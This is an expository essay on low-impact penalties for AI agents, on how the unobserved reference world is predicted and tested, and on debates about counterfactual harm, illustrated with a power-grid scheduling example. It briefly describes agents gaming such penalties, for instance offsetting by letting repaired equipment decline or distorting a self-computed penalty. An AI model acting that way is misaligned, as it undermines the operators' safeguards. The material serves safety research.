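# Validating predictions about a reference world that never comes to pass

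## Penalties measured against a world under a reference policy

Designers apply an outcome penalty to an AI agent when the results of its behaviour differ from those that a default behaviour, called the reference policy (π0), would have produced. The reference policy may be to do nothing, or to carry on with whatever people did before the agent arrived. The reference world is the world as it would have gone under the reference policy.

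Researchers in AI safety study such penalties because a designer cannot list everything an agent should leave alone. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that has to get from one point to another quickly, with a vase in the shortest path. If the reward covers only speed, the agent breaks the vase. A general penalty for departing from the reference world, where the vase is intact, protects the vase even if the designer never thought of it.

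The penalty depends on a prediction of the reference world. Once the agent acts, that world does not happen, so there are no observations of it to check the prediction against.

Suppose an AI sets the weekly maintenance schedule in each of a power grid's 100 districts. The reference policy is the schedule that human planners already use, and the outcome is whether a district has a large outage that week. Each case is one district in one week, or a district-week. If district 17 follows the AI's schedule in week 9 and has no large outage, the records show that outcome but not whether the district would also have avoided an outage under the planners' schedule.

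### A cost for changing the world

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the idea down as a modified goal:

U = u − μR

Here u is the agent's ordinary objective, such as filtering spam, R is a penalty for impact, and μ sets how heavily the penalty weighs. They keep u bounded and leave R unbounded, so that success at the task cannot pay for unlimited impact. R compares two probability distributions over how the world goes, one given that the AI is on and the other given that it never came on. (Both events need some probability, so they imagine a signal through a noisy wire deciding whether the AI starts.)

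Comparing whole worlds in this way fails because anything the AI does moves atoms, and the differences compound with time. The standard measure of difference between distributions, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is also unusable here. It is the average, over draws from one distribution, of the log of the ratio of that distribution's probability to another's. If the first distribution assigns positive probability to something the second gives probability zero, the ratio is infinite. A world without the AI running has probability zero given that the AI is on, so the divergence is infinite whether the AI deletes three junk messages or shuts down the internet.

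Armstrong and Levinstein therefore compare coarse outcome variables. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds count as the same if they agree on every variable in the list, V, and the penalty becomes the largest gap in probability for any combination of values:

R = max |P(V | AI on) − P(V | AI off)|

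They want millions or even billions of variables, so that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. They exclude any that directly track whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity use.

Using probabilities also avoids penalizing the AI for some accidental effects. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that serves apricots for breakfast to a capricious voter, who then tips a very close election. The effect is large but unforeseeable, and the probability of either result is about the same with the AI as without it.

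Later work gave the penalty a more general shape. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write it as

reward = specified reward − λ · d(current state, baseline state)

The baseline is the state a default policy would have led to, d measures the deviation from it, and λ, the counterpart of μ, scales the penalty. Much of the research has focused on d. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, the average reduction in how easily the agent can reach each possible state, compared with the baseline. This measure penalizes breaking a hundred vases more than breaking one. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, developed attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an agent for changing its ability to complete a range of other tasks.

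These measures use particular states, but in a chaotic environment a single trajectory under the default policy soon looks nothing like the agent's own, however careful the agent is. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities that average over every disturbance the agent did not cause, though in 2021 they knew of no method that did this in practice. They point out that using coarse variables alone does not solve the problem, because chaotic changes such as the weather affect those variables too.

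For the grid, the comparison of probabilities is easy to write. Let P be the distribution of outcomes under the agent's policy and Q the true distribution under the reference policy. The KL penalty is

λ · KL(P‖Q) = λ · Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

where the sum runs over the outcomes y, here "large outage" and "no large outage". Suppose a district has a large outage in 1% of weeks under the human schedule, which comes to about one a week across the grid, and in 2% of weeks under the AI's. With natural logarithms the divergence is 0.02·ln(2) + 0.98·ln(0.98/0.99), or about 0.0039. If the AI instead halved the outage rate to 0.5%, the divergence would be about 0.0015, which is still a cost. KL divergence registers a difference and ignores whether anyone welcomes it. Lindner and colleagues raise the same complaint about impact penalties generally: an agent that found a costless way to capture carbon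 dioxide alongside its task would have a reason not to.

Nobody knows Q, so the agent's actual penalty is calculated from an estimate, the baseline prediction Q̂. P is also a prediction when the agent picks a schedule, but it can be checked against whether outages occur in the following weeks. When the AI is in charge, Q̂ can't be checked this way because the weeks it describes never happen.

Even a successful search for a good value of the scale μ would not correct any error in Q̂, and the search itself might be dangerous. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a μ so large that the AI does nothing and lowering it until the AI becomes useful. They warn that the AI might do nothing for a million small steps and then become dangerous at the next one, with no safe range in between.

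### When the reference policy takes over

"What would have happened otherwise" is ambiguous until we specify when the agent stops being in control. The simplest baseline avoids this choice by using the state of the world when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues show the problem with this baseline in a toy sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer. The customer eating the dish would be an irreversible change from the starting state, so the penalty gives the agent a reason to take the dish off the belt. A usable baseline therefore has to include the changes that would happen without the agent.

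The never-deployed baseline is the world in which the agent has never acted. Armstrong and Levinstein use the pure form, in which the AI is never turned on. Later papers usually have the agent present but idle, which Lindner and colleagues note is slightly different because an agent's mere presence can affect its surroundings. For the grid in week 60, the forecaster has to estimate the outage rate if human planners had maintained the grid for all 60 weeks. This requires reconstructing more than a year of repairs, wear and storm damage that never took place.

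This baseline also gives the agent an odd incentive to undo the effects of its own actions, which the literature calls offsetting. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' toy worlds, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had never been deployed, so after collecting its reward, the agent can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. A maintenance AI that had replaced failing transformers would have the same incentive. Its grid would be more reliable than the reference grid every week from then on, and it could bring the two closer by letting the equipment decline.

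The stepwise baseline removes that pull by moving the branching point to the present, so the agent switches to the reference policy after everything it has already done. In week 60, the forecaster estimates what the outage rate would be if the human schedule took over that week, on the grid as it stands, and can inspect the actual transformers. Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), notes in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* that the stepwise baseline depends only on the previous state, while the never-deployed baseline also depends on how long the run has lasted. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) make a related distinction between counterfactual reasoning about a past in which the agent never acted and ordinary causal reasoning about what follows if the agent stops acting from here on.

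The easier forecast can miss delayed harm. Suppose the AI puts off tree-cutting for 30 weeks and a branch brings down a line in week 31. By then the stepwise baseline includes the overgrown trees, so the same branch would probably have brought down the line even if the human schedule had resumed that week. The penalty for week 31 is therefore close to zero. The usual fix is to run both worlds forward under the reference policy from the moment of each decision and compare them over many later steps, so that the AI is penalized for postponing at the time it postpones. These forward runs, called rollouts, make the forecast longer again.

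Rollouts do not fix every problem with the stepwise baseline. In an example from Vika, a car accelerates toward its destination and will run a red light and hit a pedestrian unless it later brakes. The rollout penalizes the car for the collision at the moment it accelerates. After that, the collision is the default outcome, so the stepwise baseline gives the car no reason to brake. The never-deployed baseline does, because in that world the car never set off and the pedestrian is unharmed.

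The choice of π0 is a separate decision, and doing nothing is often a bad one. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a highway, where taking no action means a crash. A power grid without maintenance would also fail, but more slowly. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts might design a default policy they know to be safe, though this takes time and is not always feasible. Another option is to leave people in charge. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy whose reference value is the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to a human. For the grid, the planners' schedule is the equivalent policy. It makes Q̂ easier to check, because people have followed it and there are records of the results.

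### Where the baseline prediction comes from

In most published experiments, the baseline comes from a simulator. Krakovna and colleagues tested their penalties in gridworlds, small worlds of squares in which a program determines every move. Turner worked in gridworlds and in environments derived from Conway's Game of Life. The program that runs such a world can also run the reference policy from any state, so the baseline can be exact and Q̂ can equal Q. But a power grid operator's simulator of transformers, weather and repair crews relies on assumptions about how equipment fails, and those may be wrong.

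The alternative to writing a simulator by hand is to learn a model from data. *WhatIf* (2026), a paper on robots that handle objects, describes a conventional learned world model as containing a probability distribution over what comes next for each possible action. Q̂ is such a distribution with the reference policy choosing the action. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives the example of a boat about to meet an unknown current. Before the boat sets out, a model can at best predict where it will end up on average over the currents it might meet. Similarly, a model trained on maintenance records could estimate how often districts like number 17 have outages under the human schedule, averaging over storms and hidden faults that the records leave out.

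The amount of modelling needed depends on the penalty. Vika observes that rolling out the do-nothing policy takes only a partial model, one that predicts the result of inaction in each state. Simulating the agent's own policy for comparison takes a complete model. When the reference policy is what people would do, even the partial model has to be larger, because it must predict what the planners would decide as well as how the equipment would respond.

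Some methods skip explicit forecasts and compare the agent's own estimates of value. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline this way. The agent estimates how well things would go in a set of imagined situations if it took an action, subtracts its estimate for taking no action, and receives a penalty when the action looks harmful. The calculation includes no outcome distribution, but the estimate for inaction takes the place of Q̂. Naiff and Goel stress that in general both the baseline and the deviation come from the agent's own world model, which is bound to be imperfect, and an agent that computes its own penalty may have reason to distort it.

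### A limit on actions instead of outcomes

A quantilizer, which the researcher Jessica Taylor introduced in 2015, stays close to a reference policy without a penalty on outcomes. It ranks the reference policy's actions by how well they serve the agent's goal and draws at random from the best fraction q of them, keeping their relative probabilities. Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference policy. Actions above the cut-off get their old probability divided by q, actions below it get zero, and the action at the cut-off gets the remainder, which never exceeds its old probability divided by q. With q = 0.1, a schedule that the planners would choose one time in 1,000 comes up at most one time in 100. If costs are never negative, a 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost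 is therefore at most ten times that of the reference policy. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, gives this figure. Calculating the bound requires knowing how likely the planners are to choose each schedule, but it requires no forecast of outages. Ten times the planners' expected cost is reassuring only if that cost is small, however, which is again a claim about the reference world. Taylor also found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, which matters for any agent that chooses a schedule every week.

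### Potential outcomes and the fundamental problem

Statisticians working in medicine, farming and education faced the problem of an unobserved reference world long before AI researchers did. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, set out the framework that most of them now use and credited it to Donald Rubin. In this framework, a unit u, such as a patient or a plot of land, can receive either a treatment t or a control c. The unit has two potential outcomes, Yt(u) if it gets the treatment and Yc(u) if it gets the control. The effect of the treatment on that unit is the difference, Yt(u) − Yc(u).

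Holland's "fundamental problem of causal inference" is that nobody can observe both Yt(u) and Yc(u) on the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect of the treatment on that unit. His example is a fourth grader who spends a year in either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one. The year-end test gives a score for the programme the student took, and no score exists for the other.

In the grid the unit is a district-week, the treatment is the AI's schedule and the control is the human one. Suppose the operator phases the AI in, so that some districts still follow the planners. With made-up entries, the record looks like this:

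| District-week | Schedule in force | Outage under the AI's schedule | Outage under the human schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| District 17, week 9 | AI | no | ? |
| District 17, week 10 | AI | yes | ? |
| District 42, week 9 | human | ? | no |
| District 42, week 10 | human | ? | no |

Every row has a question mark, and more data would only add more rows with question marks. The table also relies on the assumption that an outage in one district depends only on that district's schedule. Real districts share repair crews and transmission lines, so an engineer would want to check that assumption.

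Holland describes two ways around the problem, and both need assumptions that cannot be fully tested with the data. His "scientific solution" treats some observations as interchangeable. Someone who flicks a light switch off and on believes they have seen both potential outcomes, because they assume that the lamp behaves the same from minute to minute and that the first flick did not alter it. Maintenance breaks the second assumption. A transformer that the AI's schedule replaced in week 9 is still new in week 10, so switching to the planners' schedule in week 10 does not show what that schedule would have produced on a grid the AI had not altered.

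The statistical solution estimates the average effect across many units instead of the effect on a single unit. It compares the average outcome of units that get the treatment with that of units that get the control. Confounding can bias this comparison when some factor influences both which action a unit gets and what happens to it. Suppose half the districts have old equipment and half have new. Under the human schedule, the old districts have a large outage in 1.6% of weeks and the new ones in 0.4%, for an average of 1%. The operator worries about the old districts and assigns them to the AI. All the recorded weeks under the human schedule then come from new districts, so the recorded outage rate is 0.4% instead of 1%.

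An analyst who used 0.4% as Q̂ for the AI's districts would be wrong by a factor of four. Even if the AI copied the planners' schedule exactly, its districts would have outages in 1.6% of weeks, and the penalty would include a gap of 1.2 percentage points that the AI did not cause. Holland shows that when a treatment has the same effect on every unit, the observed difference between the groups equals that effect plus the difference that would have existed between them under the control. Here the effect is zero, so the difference under the control accounts for all 1.2 points.

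Randomization removes the second part on average. If the operator tosses a coin for each district-week, neither the age of the equipment nor anything else about the district, recorded or not, influences which schedule applies. Both groups then have about the same mix of old and new districts, and the gap between their outage rates estimates the average effect of the AI's schedule. Holland concludes that where randomization is possible, an analyst can always estimate that average, and can do so accurately with enough units. He also warns that if the effect varies widely from unit to unit, even a carefully estimated average may be irrelevant to a particular unit of interest.

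## What an experiment could reveal and what nothing could

Randomization estimates averages, so it can check a baseline prediction only if the penalty depends on averages. Some outcome penalties do, such as the KL penalty, which compares the distributions P and Q, and Armstrong and Levinstein's R, which also compares probabilities. For such a penalty, a grid operator could test Q̂ by running the planners' schedule on comparable district-weeks and counting the outages. If the true outage rate were 20%, the observed rate in 1,000 such district-weeks would usually fall within 2.5 percentage points of it.

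A case-level penalty, such as a fixed charge for every outage that the planners' schedule would have avoided, compares what happened in a case with what would have happened in that same case. If district 17 has an outage in week 10 under the AI's schedule, the charge depends on whether district 17 would also have had one that week under the planners' schedule. Running the planners' schedule in district 42, or in district 17 a week later, would not show this. Lindner and colleagues' general formula, which uses the distance between the current state and a baseline state, is also case-level whenever the baseline is one particular state.

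In a gridworld with no randomness, each policy leads to a single outcome from a given start, so the two kinds of penalty depend on the same facts. They depend on different facts once chance or hidden causes affect the result.

### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, describe as seeing, doing and imagining. For the grid they are:

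- **Association:** How often do outages occur in the district-weeks that happened to follow the planners' schedule?
- **Intervention:** How often would outages occur if the operator imposed the planners' schedule?
- **Counterfactual:** District 17 followed the AI's schedule and had an outage. Would it have had one under the planners' schedule?

Q belongs to the second level. The charge for avoidable outages belongs to the third.

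Even perfect data at one level are generally not enough to answer questions at the next, because different mechanisms can produce the same data. In the earlier example, the outage rate was 0.4% under the planners and 1.6% under the AI because the AI had the older districts. The same rates could arise in a grid where all districts are alike and the AI's schedule quadruples the outage rate. If the records omit the equipment's age, they would be the same for both grids, however many years they covered. An experiment could distinguish the grids, because imposing the planners' schedule on the AI's districts would lower the outage rate only in the second.

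*Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024), a paper on altering pictures with causal models, restates a general theorem that the causal models in which a lower level determines a higher one have measure zero. Roughly, a model picked at random would almost never be one of them. The theorem applies when no further assumptions are added to the data. Randomization, for example, takes an analyst from the first level to the second, but each district-week still gets only one schedule.

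### What a perfect trial leaves open

Suppose that outages in a stormy season have probability 0.3 under the AI's schedule and 0.2 under the planners', and that a randomized trial is large enough to measure both probabilities exactly. How often does the AI's schedule cause an outage that would not have happened under the planners' schedule?

Every district-week falls into one of four groups, with shares a, b, c and d:

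| | Outage under the planners' schedule | No outage under the planners' schedule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage under the AI's schedule | a | b | 0.3 |
| No outage under the AI's schedule | c | d | 0.7 |
| Total | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

The trial supplies the totals, and the question is about b. The top row gives b = 0.3 − a. Since a is part of the first column, it cannot exceed 0.2, so b is at least 0.1. Since a cannot be negative, b is at most 0.3. Both extremes are possible: a = 0.2 leaves c = 0 and d = 0.7, while a = 0 leaves c = 0.2 and d = 0.5. In general, if p is the outage rate under the agent and q the rate under the reference policy,

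max(0, p − q) ≤ b ≤ min(p, 1 − q)

At the lower end, the AI causes outages in 10% of district-weeks and never prevents one. At the upper end, it causes every outage that occurs under its control and prevents every outage that the planners would have had. In both cases, the difference between caused and prevented outages, b − c, is 0.1 and the KL divergence is about 0.028. A charge of λ for each caused outage could average anywhere from 0.1λ to 0.3λ, and a bigger trial would not narrow that range. Without randomization, the operator would have only worst-case bounds on the rates themselves.

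Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, derive the same bounds for medical treatment. In their example, 49% of patients recover with treatment and 21% without it. Between 28% and 49% of patients therefore recover only if treated, and between 0% and 21% recover only if untreated. They show that each range shrinks to a single value only when the outcome of one of the two actions is certain, which they call a most unusual state of affairs.

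Background information can narrow the range. Suppose half the districts have old equipment, with outage rates of 0.6 under the AI and 0.2 under the planners. The other half have new equipment, with rates of 0 under the AI and 0.2 under the planners. The overall rates are still 0.3 and 0.2. The AI causes outages in between 0.4 and 0.6 of weeks in the old districts and in none in the new ones. Across all districts, the share of weeks in which it causes an outage is therefore between 0.2 and 0.3.

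Assuming that the AI's schedule never prevents an outage removes the range altogether, because c is then zero and b must be 0.1. A trial can sometimes refute this assumption, as the results from the new districts do here, but it cannot confirm it. Even if the AI did worse in every group of districts the operator could distinguish, it might still be preventing some outages in each group.

### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

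Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) argue in *Counterfactual harm* that people care what share of outcomes a treatment causes. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. Both treatments have a recovery rate of 80%, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour the first, because nobody who dies after taking it would have lived without it.

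They define harm as the amount by which a person would have been better off under a default action, counting only the cases where the person would have been better off. With survival worth 1 and death worth 0, the expected harm is the probability that a patient dies after treatment but would have lived without it. It is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. An agent that avoids harm maximizes

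V = U − λh

where U is the person's utility, h is the harm and λ sets how much extra weight harm receives. This is a case-level outcome penalty, and the default action or policy plays the part of π0.

The figure of 0.1 for treatment 2 depends on an assumption as well as the recovery rates. Richens and colleagues assume that an allergy to the treatment is independent of whether a patient would survive untreated, so the harm is 0.2 × 0.5. The harm would be 0 if the allergy affected only patients who would have died anyway, and 0.2 if it affected only those who would have lived. For treatment 1, the recovery rates alone also allow any harm from 0 to 0.2, and the value of 0 comes from the description of how the drug works. Nobody could tell the two treatments apart from a trial that recorded only deaths and recoveries.

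Richens and colleagues use this gap to argue for counterfactual objectives. They prove that for any objective calculated only from actions, circumstances and actual outcomes, some change in the environment would make an agent with that objective choose needlessly harmful actions, even after retraining. The proof requires a default action and two alternatives, none of which is so good or bad in itself that the outcome stops mattering. It constructs environments with identical outcome statistics but different amounts of harm. An agent with the right causal model of each environment would act well in it, but no outcome data could show the agent which environment it was in, because the statistics are the same.

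They suggest using the upper bound on harm when the causal model is unknown. This is cautious, but it can remove most of the baseline's influence. On the grid, the upper bound is min(0.3, 0.8) = 0.3, so the charge would cover every outage under the AI's schedule. The planners' rate of 0.2 would affect the charge only if it rose above 0.7.

### Reusing the random numbers

A simulator can produce both outcomes for a single case. It stores the random numbers it used for district 17 in week 10, restores the starting state and runs the planners' schedule with those numbers. The same storm then arrives at the same hour in both runs, so any difference in outages comes from the schedule. Richens and colleagues mention simulations as an exception to the usual difficulty, because the state of the noise is known in a simulation.

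But the programmer decides what the random numbers do. Suppose a simulator draws a number r between 0 and 1 for each district-week, and consider three ways of using it:

| Rule for outages | Share the AI causes | Share the AI prevents |
|---|---|---|
| AI's schedule: r below 0.3. Planners' schedule: r below 0.2 | 0.10 | 0 |
| AI's schedule: r below 0.3. Planners' schedule: r above 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
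| A separate random number for each schedule | 0.24 | 0.14 |

All three programs give outage rates of 0.3 and 0.2, so all three would match a perfect trial. They differ in how they pair outcomes across the two schedules, and matching the trial would not be evidence that any of these pairings is true of the world.

Knowing the physics can make some pairings more believable than others. Maintenance does not change the weather, so both runs can reasonably use the same storm. It is harder to say whether a worn insulator that failed on Tuesday would have lasted until Friday if a crew had visited a different substation on Monday.

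Richens and colleagues make the same kind of assumption in an illustrative drug study. They used a model of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, fitted to randomized trials, to calculate the expected harm at each dose. A dose lower than the most effective one cut the expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%. Their calculation uses the same random draws for a patient's response with and without the drug, so part of the noise cancels. They prove in their appendix that a model with independent responses exists for any set of outcome distributions. Such a model would fit the trials equally well and could give a different figure for harm.

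### Which counterfactuals an experiment can sample

Raghavan and Bareinboim asked which third-level distributions an experimenter could sample physically, by measuring all the relevant quantities on the same unit. Their main assumption is that a unit can go through each causal mechanism at most once. A patient who has taken a drug cannot go back and not take it. An antidote would not restore the original unit, because the patient may have developed a tolerance and is in effect a new one.

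Under that assumption, no experiment can jointly sample a unit's outcomes under two different actions if the action affects the outcome at all. This is Holland's fundamental problem of causal inference, which Raghavan and Bareinboim derive as a special case. Two methods allow experiments to sample from other counterfactual distributions.

One method is to record which option would naturally have been chosen and then randomize which one is used. The grid operator could write down which schedule they would choose for each district before tossing the coin. The trial would then show how the districts the operator would have given to the AI fare under the planners' schedule. In the earlier example with old equipment, the result would be 1.6%, the baseline needed for the AI's districts. This is a third-level quantity because it combines the operator's natural choice with the outcome of a different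 one.

The other method gives different versions of the same fact to different mechanisms. Raghavan and Bareinboim describe a college that uses one model to screen applicants for admission and another for a scholarship, where only an applicant's name indicates race. The college can send each model a copy of the same application with a different name, then observe the admission decision for one race together with the scholarship decision for another. They simulated 1,000 classifiers trained with fairness measures based on ordinary interventions, and nearly half still discriminated by more than the study's 5% threshold. Classifiers trained with the counterfactual measure almost always stayed within it.

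Their general test traces each outcome back through its causes. No experiment can sample a combination of outcomes that requires the same variable to take its value under two different settings. Suppose the maintenance schedule determines crew hours, which affect both outages and overtime pay. Nobody could observe outages under the AI's schedule together with overtime under the planners' schedule in the same district-week, because the crews would have to work two different sets of hours. But if the schedule went separately to the crews and to the office that orders spare parts, the operator could send the AI's schedule to one and the planners' to the other.

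When no variable has to appear twice, sampling is possible if the experimenter has a correct diagram of what causes what and can set each variable separately for each thing it directly affects. Real equipment often does not allow such separate settings. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) restates the criterion and separates it from the question of meaning, since a counterfactual can be well defined even if no available experiment measures it. The share of outages that the AI causes is one such quantity, whereas the operator can sample Q directly wherever they can impose the planners' schedule on comparable cases.

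### Dawid's objection

The statistician Philip Dawid thinks claims about such pairs of outcomes should play no part in decisions. In *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, Dawid (2000) points out that nobody can observe counterfactual outcomes or check assumptions about them, yet conclusions may depend on those assumptions. He also proposed a rule he calls Jeffreys's Law, under which models that no observation can tell apart should lead to the same inference. The three simulators break this rule because they match on everything observable but give three different penalties.

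The disagreement can affect which schedule the operator uses. Suppose a new schedule would lower the outage rate from 0.2 to 0.15, and the operator gives each outage the schedule causes twice the weight of each one it prevents. If outages under the two schedules are independent, the new schedule causes outages in 12% of district-weeks and prevents them in 17%, so the operator rejects it. If every outage under the new schedule would also have happened under the old one, the new schedule causes none and prevents outages in 5% of district-weeks, so the operator accepts it. No trial could show which decision is right by the operator's standard.

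Dawid and Senn add an ethical argument and call the counterfactual approach to treatment "dangerously misguided". A doctor who always chooses the treatment with the higher recovery rate for patients like the one at hand will see the most recoveries, so any rule that sometimes chooses differently leads to fewer recoveries. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about deaths. Dawid and Senn make an exception for systems that are fully deterministic and completely understood, where both outcomes are known in advance. Simple gridworlds are like this, which is one reason success with case-level penalties there is weak evidence that they would work on a power grid.

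Pearl replied in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference* (2000) that counterfactuals have testable implications. His example is a person whose headache went away after they took aspirin. If the aspirin was responsible, it should be more likely than average to help this person with later headaches, and an experimenter can check that over repeated episodes. The test assumes that the person stays the same from one headache to the next, which Pearl considers testable in principle. That assumption may be a good approximation for a drug that leaves the body within a day, but it is a poor one for maintenance, because the effects of repairs carry over from week to week.

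Another dispute is whether a preference for avoiding caused harm is coherent. In *Russian roulette* (2024), Gelman and Mikhaeil consider a choice between a gun with one bullet in six chambers and a gun with one in seven. Suppose a rule gives half as much credit for a life the seven-chamber gun would save as for one the six-chamber gun would save. If the outcomes are independent, the rule recommends the six-chamber gun, which is more likely to kill. They propose treating each potential outcome as a probability of survival and applying the preferences to those probabilities.

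Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, defend the original preferences by applying the same numbers to a different case. A judge can release an arrested person or demand cash bail, which may keep the person in jail. With bail, 6/7 of people are not rearrested, compared with 5/6 with release. If the outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for about 14% of people and causes one for about 12%. A judge who puts more weight on harm done by the state could reasonably choose release. Koch and colleagues prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility if they apply to the full set of potential outcomes.

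This answers the objection that the preferences are incoherent, but it does not make them testable. Koch and colleagues themselves report that trials can determine the expected value only for additive utilities, which depend on each potential outcome separately. On the grid, an additive rule could subtract one point from the AI's score for each outage under its schedule and add one point for each outage under the planners'. The average score is −0.1 however the outcomes under the two schedules are paired. A rule that subtracts more for causing an outage than it adds for preventing one is not additive, and its average depends on the pairing.

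In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) agrees with Dawid that a model should not invent hidden variables just to make the world deterministic, and with Pearl that counterfactuals still have probabilities. He argues that if a model includes every real cause and some chance remains, outcomes under different actions must be independent given those causes. On the grid, if no further causes distinguished one district-week from another, the AI would cause outages in 24% of district-weeks. Finding every cause is very hard in practice, and Beckers thinks the approach is mainly useful for systems people have built, such as computer programs and some manufacturing processes.

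Rankings by counterfactual harm can also be inconsistent when there are more than two options. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025), a reply to this line of work, describes a hypothetical case in which tuberculosis patients can receive strong antibiotics, weak antibiotics or no treatment. Strong antibiotics help at least half of patients compared with no treatment, and weak antibiotics help at least half compared with strong ones. Yet weak antibiotics leave at least two thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would. An operator that made each newly approved schedule the reference policy for the next one could similarly end up with a schedule it would have rejected at the start. Comparing every candidate with the planners' original schedule would avoid this.

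### Comparing probabilities instead of trajectories

For an outcome penalty, the practical lesson from Dawid's objection is to compare distributions wherever possible. The 2021 suggestion by Lindner and colleagues to average over outside disturbances does this, although their reason for it was chaos. It replaces the distance between two particular states with a divergence between two probabilities:

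p(sₜ | A) and p(sₜ | B)

Here sₜ is the state at time t, A is the sequence of actions the agent took, and B is the sequence the baseline prescribes. Lindner and colleagues observe that an agent that predicts consequences in more detail will find more differences between individual trajectories, and so will have more reason to do nothing. Averaging over outside disturbances would reduce that effect. It would also move the baseline from the third level to the second, where an experiment can test it.

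Comparing only overall distributions leaves out some effects people care about. If outages occur in 20% of district-weeks under either schedule, the KL penalty is zero, even if the AI's schedule causes every outage that occurs under it and prevents every outage that would have occurred under the planners' schedule. Treatments 1 and 2 would also get the same penalty. The operator can detect some of these effects by comparing distributions within groups, such as old and new districts, which would reveal a shift of outages from one group to the other. But each division leaves fewer cases for testing the baseline, and a group with only one member allows no comparison.

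### A single world

A distribution-level penalty can be tested only if there are comparable cases. The never-deployed baseline for a whole grid in week 60 has no comparable cases within that grid, because the grid has only one 60-week history. Raghavan and Bareinboim's procedure begins by drawing units from a population, each of which goes through a mechanism once. With a population of one, the operator must choose between observing a single outcome from P and a single outcome from Q.

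A single outcome would reveal little. Suppose one forecaster gives a 20% chance of a nationwide blackout under the planners and another gives 30%, and the operator keeps the planners in charge to find out. A blackout would favour the second forecaster by a factor of only 1.5, and the absence of one would favour the first by a factor of about 1.14. If the AI is in charge instead, there is no outcome under the planners to compare with either forecast.

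The operator might compare its grid with other countries' grids, if they are similar enough, or switch schedules at random from week to week, if the effects of one week's schedule fade before the next. Neither method suits a one-time decision with lasting effects, such as permanently closing a country's only control centre. An engineer can still test parts of the forecast, for example by measuring how transformers age or by checking how planners responded to past storms. Combining those parts into a prediction for the whole grid requires assumptions about how they interact, and the combined prediction can be tested only if the control centre stays open.

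## How an error in the predicted baseline changes the penalty

An operator can test Q̂ by running the planners' schedule and recording what happens, but a prediction that fits those outcomes closely can still give a badly wrong penalty. Subtracting the intended penalty from the charged one shows why. The terms that depend only on P cancel, which leaves

KL(P‖Q̂) − KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [Q(y) / Q̂(y)]

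The right-hand side is the average, over the outcomes the agent produces, of the log of the true reference probability divided by the predicted one. If it is negative, the agent pays too little. (This derivation is original, as are the grid calculations below. It assumes that Q and Q̂ are above zero wherever P is.)

Running the reference policy tests the same log ratio averaged over Q instead of P:

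Σ Q(y) log [Q(y) / Q̂(y)] = KL(Q‖Q̂)

Because a KL divergence is never negative, a forecast that will make the agent's penalty far too small appears, on average over reference cases, to make it slightly too large.

Researchers who train agents to imitate experts face a similar asymmetry. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) points out that demonstrations are enough to calculate KL(expert‖agent) but not KL(agent‖expert), which requires the expert's probability for whatever the agent does.

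### A rare outage

Suppose a district under the planners has a severe outage in one week out of 10,000, or about one every two years across the grid. The forecaster predicts one week out of 100. The AI is considering a schedule that would cause severe outages in one week out of 10.

| | Severe outage | No severe outage |
|---|---|---|
| True reference probability, Q | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Predicted reference probability, Q̂ | 0.01 | 0.99 |
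| Probability under the AI, P | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| log(Q/Q̂) | −4.605 | +0.010 |

The intended penalty is 0.596 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), but the predicted baseline gives a penalty of 0.144 nats, about a quarter of the intended amount. Averaged over reference cases, the error is only 0.0095 nats. This average is small because the large error in the outage column has a weight of 1 in 10,000 under the planners, whereas its weight under the AI is 1 in 10.

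### How many reference cases it takes

The operator needs little data to find this particular mistake. If severe outages occurred in 1% of weeks, the probability of seeing none in 300 district-weeks would be just under 5%. The operator could therefore reject the forecast at the usual 95% level after using the planners' schedule in all 100 districts for three weeks without a severe outage.

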